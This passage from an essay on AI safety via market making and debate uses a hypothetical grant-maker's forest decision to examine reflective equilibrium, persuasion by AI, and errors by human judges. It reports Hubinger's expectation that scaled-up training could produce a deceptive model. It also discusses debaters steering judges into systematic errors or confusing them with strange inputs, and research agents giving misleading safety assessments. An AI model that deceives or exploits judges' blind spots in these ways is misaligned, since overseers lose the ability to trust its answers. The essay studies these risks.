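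Some combination of these remedies seems better than any one alone. Fresh assessors could settle today's bets under today's rule, while a separate group considers proposals for later questions and Hugh stays free to spend his money differently. This should work reasonably well for a long series of similar grants, where he needs to correct a bad rule only once. It works least well for a single large decision of a new kind, because once he has found the right rule, there may be no later question to apply it to.

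## Whether the recovered verdict deserves endorsement

Suppose Hugh's forecasters are honest, nobody argues about the rules, and every audit shows that the mechanism predicts his careful verdicts. Then he has the answer about the forest that he would reach on reflection. Whether he should act on it depends on how good his reflection is. The audits don't measure that, because they compare the forecasts with his own verdicts.

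### Convincing after every reply

A prediction in market making settles only when Adv can find no argument that would change it. Shah liked the simplicity of looking for the point where a person stops changing their mind, but warned that a person can reach this point and still be wrong. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger acknowledged that even if training produced a model that reported exactly what Hugh would finally conclude, the answer might not be good, because some false arguments might convince a person more than any true one, even after they had heard every possible counterargument.

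Suppose the forest is a bad purchase. A false argument alone would raise the probability that Hugh approves it to 80%, and the true reply alone would lower it to 30%. Once he has read both, it stays at 75% whatever else he reads. M learns to predict 75%, Adv can earn no further reward, and every audit matches the prediction. This case is much milder than the answer *V*, which took over everyone who read it, and it seems much more likely.

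Hubinger hoped cross-examination would help. It should remove many bad arguments, since being able to invent facts gives a persuader a large advantage. But it can't expose an argument that Adv itself believes, or stop Hugh from weighing true facts badly. Hubinger also thought, without much confidence, that Hugh would probably end up with a better answer than in debate.

Hugh could estimate how often he settles on something false by mixing in questions that other people have already answered. If he settles on answers to 100 such questions and eight are wrong, he knows roughly how far to trust himself on land titles and dam permits. He can't do the same for questions like whether one rare frog matters more than a thousand common ones, because nobody has a list of answers to compare with his.

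### Consistent but unreasonable

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a similar objection to reflective equilibrium in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone who starts with the considered judgment that people are morally required to kill at random now and then, and who still holds it after applying the method perfectly. Kelly and McGrath think the belief is still unreasonable, so following the method perfectly isn't enough. One could let people start only from judgments they are already justified in holding, but then most of the justification would come from those judgments instead of the method, and somebody would still have to explain what justifies them.

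The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has defended reflective equilibrium as the only defensible method, arguing that the apparent alternatives are illusory. Anyone who condemns the random killer presumably does so because his belief conflicts with judgments she holds on reflection. The lack of an alternative is a good reason to keep using the method, but the killer could give the same reason for trusting his own results.

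Christiano's equation *J* = *R*[*J*] has the same limitation. Hugh's stable judgment can ignore the people in the forest if he has never thought they matter and none of his other beliefs conflict with ignoring them. Universality wouldn't help, because it concerns how much people can work out, whatever values they start from. A foundation could reduce this risk by appointing several assessors with different starting views. Their agreement would depend less on any one person's blind spots, though it wouldn't reveal a blind spot they all shared.

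### The idealised adviser

Other philosophers have used ideal reflection to define what is good for a person. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton defines it as what the person would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. *Moral Realism*, from the same year, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An idealised Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

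Railton's adviser says what Lonnie should want in Lonnie's position, which may differ from what the adviser would want for himself. Hugh's assessor should likewise be instructed to decide what the actual Hugh ought to fund, because he will have to live with the grant. After five hours of study, Hugh might be keen on a complicated forestry project that needs close supervision, and he would know enough to supervise it. But the actual Hugh will have only ten minutes a day.

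In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the way such accounts require. He argues that an adviser who compares possible lives must know what each is like from the inside. If the adviser lives them one after another, memories of the earlier lives change how the later ones feel. For example, a sheltered religious life feels different to someone who remembers twenty worldlier ones. Sobel also considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, but he doubts that anyone could absorb them all at once and still compare the lives reliably.

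Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that people appreciate a life through their own traits and concerns, and that no single person could have all the traits needed to appreciate every life. An adviser who had changed enough to do so might be so unlike the original person that the original person would have little reason to trust the adviser about what is good for her.

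A defender can reply that most decisions need much less information. Lonnie's adviser has to know about dehydration, not about every life Lonnie could lead. Hugh can compare two ways of protecting a forest without knowing what it is like to be a monk. I think this reply succeeds for choices about means, but it is weaker when Hugh asks what he should care about.

The order of information can matter even for small decisions, because what people learn first affects how they interpret the rest. Six reports can be read in 720 orders. Suppose Hugh has 40 fresh assessors study the forest. Twenty read the biologist's report first, and 14 of them approve the purchase. The other twenty read the land survey first, and six approve. If these proportions are typical, a forecaster who doesn't know which order Hugh will use should report 50%, which Hugh could mistake for ordinary uncertainty about the forest.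 Separate contracts for the two orders would trade at 70 and 30 cents, showing him that approval depends on the order.

Hugh could then rely only on verdicts that come out the same in nearly every order. He wouldn't have to choose a correct order, but he would have no answer about the forest.

### Liberal democracy in 1690

Wei Dai asked Hubinger what M would do with a question like whether liberal democracy was a good idea in 1690. Dai pointed out that people still don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading widely where speech is free. M might predict a person's opinion after too little reflection. This would do less damage if the person were still uncertain at that point, but Dai thought most people would find it hard to stay uncertain.

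Hubinger said that nobody knows how M would behave, but he offered some guesses. He expected M to be deceptive if developers simply scaled up the methods of the time. If it wasn't deceptive, he thought it would probably pursue some strange substitute for the intended goal. If it did try to report Hugh's opinion after some number of rounds, he doubted it would use a fixed cutoff. It might instead average Hugh's opinions over many possible stopping points, giving exponentially less weight to later ones.

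Such an average would still favour early opinions. Suppose the average stopping point is 20 rounds, and Hugh would give liberal democracy a 20% chance of being a good idea until some argument permanently raised his estimate to 80%.

| Round in which Hugh changes his mind | M's report |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 100 | 20% |

If the decisive argument comes after 100 rounds, it has almost no effect on M's answer.

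Dai was worried about urgent decisions with large consequences, such as whether to join a proposed system of government run by AI or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger agreed that this deserved serious attention. He would prefer to avoid irreversible decisions while people are still working things out, though he accepted that this might be impossible. He also hoped that better AI would solve the problem. If developers can make a system honestly report everything that a capable AI knows, its advice should improve as AI does. That advice would help with the game theory of voting, but it is less clear that it would help people decide how much liberty to give up for security.

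Shah, who gave the coin example, doubted that training would reach settled answers unless the person specifically guided it there. If he is right, M's answers could be unreliable even on questions that need little reflection.

People are still debating Dai's example. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) concludes that the usual arguments for markets and democracy would largely survive advanced AI and the settlement of space. It also criticises the "long reflection", a proposal that humanity take a long time to work out its values before making irreversible choices. It argues that this sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. This could happen, for example, because somebody has to stop everyone else from acting in the meantime.

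The paper credits democratic institutions with correcting errors and accommodating reasonable disagreement. This suggests that people can act without a final verdict by preferring decisions they can revise. Hugh could lease the forest for ten years instead of buying it, and think again when the lease runs out. But he can't always choose a course he can revise, since a species that dies out while he reflects won't come back.

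Dai has since become more pessimistic about the time available. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that some AI risks other than takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause in AI development that might last several decades. One example is the risk to the welfare of AI systems, since protecting it may depend on understanding consciousness.

### Whether the judges are good enough

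The safety case by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues also depends on human judgment. In the version posted by UK AISI, they imagine a complete debate, with every possible argument and counterargument and a simulated human judge ruling on every line. This would be too large to run, so the real debate is a shortcut to the same result. They have to assume that the complete debate would give true answers, which requires what they call "good human input". They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish.

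Judges' consistent errors are a greater concern than their random ones. If judges pick the wrong winner at random 10% of the time, the better answer still receives a higher reward on average. But if they always make the same mistake on 2% of questions, more training makes the model better at giving the wrong answers they prefer.

The safety case suggests testing judges with trial debates. In fields such as mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. Judges who do well there may do worse in other fields, where researchers can look only for biases they already know about. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Earlier trials may have been too encouraging. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzed work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an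 advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Even with good judges, a debate might produce a verdict that doesn't deserve endorsement. According to the safety case, people learn some truths only by seeing many examples, and can't defend them step by step. An experienced forester might correctly sense that a forest is dying but lose the debate. A debater could also change the meaning of a word between sub-claims. In one sub-claim, "protected" could mean that a law forbids logging, and in another, that nobody logs there. If each judge sees only one sub-claim, nobody will notice the change.

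In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposed a protocol that tolerates some systematic mistakes. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of all questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives this many errors wherever they fall. To keep Bob consistent, the organisers save a copy of him at the start, let the copy decide which answers to replace, and check on a random sample that it doesn't replace too many.

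Much depends on what "all questions" means. If ε is 1% and people normally face a million different questions, they may be wrong about 10,000 of them. A judge might answer only 30 questions in a debate, and trained debaters could steer the debate so that all 30 come from those 10,000. Irving points this out and concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make debate safe.

Dai raised the opposite problem, using an analogy with computer programs. In Hugh's case, the questions relevant to the forest surely make up less than 1% of all ordinary questions. If Bob can choose which answers to replace after hearing what the debate is about, he can replace every relevant one, and Alice will lose however good her case is.

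Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. Irving suggested having larger and more expert teams spend longer on some of them. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing". The first method would compare quick judgments with slow ones, much as Hugh's audits do, so it would miss any mistake that people still make after long study. Another commenter objected that a single error rate is too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under someone's influence, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction.

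Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), three of whom had earlier co-written the safety case, describe a related danger in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They discuss plans to have AI agents do the research on making AI safe. Much of this research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that the agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the research.

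A post also titled *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that debate may not solve this, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose each of ten surveys, taken alone, doubles the odds that the forest is healthy. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but only double them if all ten copied the same measurements. Hugh could approve every survey individually and still be far too confident that the forest is healthy, because he treated copied surveys as independent.

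### Philosophy under pressure

Dai objected to the safety case mainly because debaters might confront judges with kinds of questions the judges had never considered. People can handle unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, but this is slow, and Dai thought AI systems might find it hard to learn. One reply was that developers could keep the questions similar to those in training and continue to train the system during use. Dai answered that the problem could also arise during training, for example if a debater found a strange input that confused the judge.

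Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from questions people usually get right. Developers could also turn part of a subject into formal rules, check them against human judgments on familiar cases, and then rely less on human judgment elsewhere.

Dai doubted that anybody could quickly become confident in such rules. Formal theories of rational decision and of learning from evidence had looked good at first, but philosophers later found cases where they fail. Irving saw the same theories as successes, pointing out that Newtonian physics is also wrong but works across a large range of cases.

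Dai then argued that philosophy depends on the path it takes, because people who accept a mistaken idea are hard to talk out of it. Dai's examples were the split between analytic and continental traditions in Western philosophy and the confident disagreements that persist among analytic philosophers. Dai hoped that people left to themselves make progress over time, but thought the process was fragile and "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure". This is Sobel's and Rosati's problem of order with an opponent added, since an arguer trained to win is rewarded for finding whatever order of ideas leads the judge to the conclusion it is arguing for.

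Dai also asked what would happen if people built an AI that answered all physics questions with Newton's theory. He expected a disaster if the AI had adversaries. Irving replied that physicists had begun to see the limits of Newton's theory long before they had a better one. A debate might likewise establish that a question lies outside the range of a theory, even if the judge could never understand the theory that replaces it. The system would then decline to answer, which would make it less useful. Irving acknowledged that this approach fails if people can survive only by using the better theory, for instance because their competitors use it.

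This reply seems reasonable for questions where people can recognise the limits of what they know. It is less reassuring about ethics, because the random killer in Kelly and McGrath's example sees nothing wrong with his theory. A third participant argued that ethics has no hidden right answer to discover, so people have to deliberate and decide what they want. They agreed that humanity could waste much of the future by deliberating in the wrong way, but considered this a separate problem from getting debate to work. The safety case leaves out value judgements too, but Hugh can't leave them out, because deciding what to value is a large part of his job.

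### How far AI arguments move people

Recent experiments give some idea of how strong the pressure on judges might be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three studies in which people in the United Kingdom talked with AI models about political issues. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the studies involved nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages moved people about seven points and the conversations about ten. A month later, at least 36% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

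PsyPost also describes a study by another group in which a chatbot supporting a ballot measure raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. When it opposed the measure, support among those in favour fell considerably. The same group found that preferences between presidential candidates shifted by only a few points, and about a third of that effect lasted more than a month. Hugh's opinion of an unfamiliar forest is probably more like an opinion on a ballot measure than like loyalty to a candidate.

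The effect can be larger and last longer. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with representative American samples, one on the war in Ukraine and one on immigration. In the first, AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted for a month. Lower polarization may be good for politics, but it isn't evidence that the participants' views became more accurate, since people can converge on a mistake.

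In two studies of controversial American issues, Argyle et al. (2025) found AI about equally persuasive whether people engaged more deeply with its argument or merely read it. Tailoring the message to the person also made little difference. In one condition, described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), participants had to debate the AI for six turns while it offered counterarguments and asked follow-up questions. By contrast, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found an advantage for conversation, so it is still unclear how much interaction adds.

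Persuasion can also make people surer of themselves. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people discussed controversial policies in Hebrew with an AI model or a person. The AI and human partners changed participants' opinions by similar amounts, and in most conditions participants became more confident. A confident assessor will probably stop looking for objections sooner, so her verdict could look settled when it isn't.

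*Durable attitude change using active processing*, a thesis, followed people for longer. They talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that used one of four kinds of argument: appeals to consequences, moral duties or emotion, or a story. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. After seven weeks, only the stories still had an effect, though attitudes overall remained changed at 18 weeks. In a second study, people who vividly remembered the conversation showed more change, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference, which suggests that a person's view can outlast their memory of the reasons for it.

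None of these experiments tested an assessor who was trying to reach a careful verdict, and in most of them nobody argued the other side. Participants also had only minutes, while Hugh has five hours. The results still suggest asking him for a second verdict a month later and settling the bets on that one. If an argument moved him from 50% to 60% on the day and 36% of the effect remained after a month, he would then be at about 54%, and forecasters would have less reason to predict the temporary part of the shift.

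The delay would have drawbacks. Hugh might forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so he would need to reread the evidence before deciding again, preferably without the arguers' commentary. He would also have to wait a month to settle each bet, and a good story about the forest might still influence him after that.
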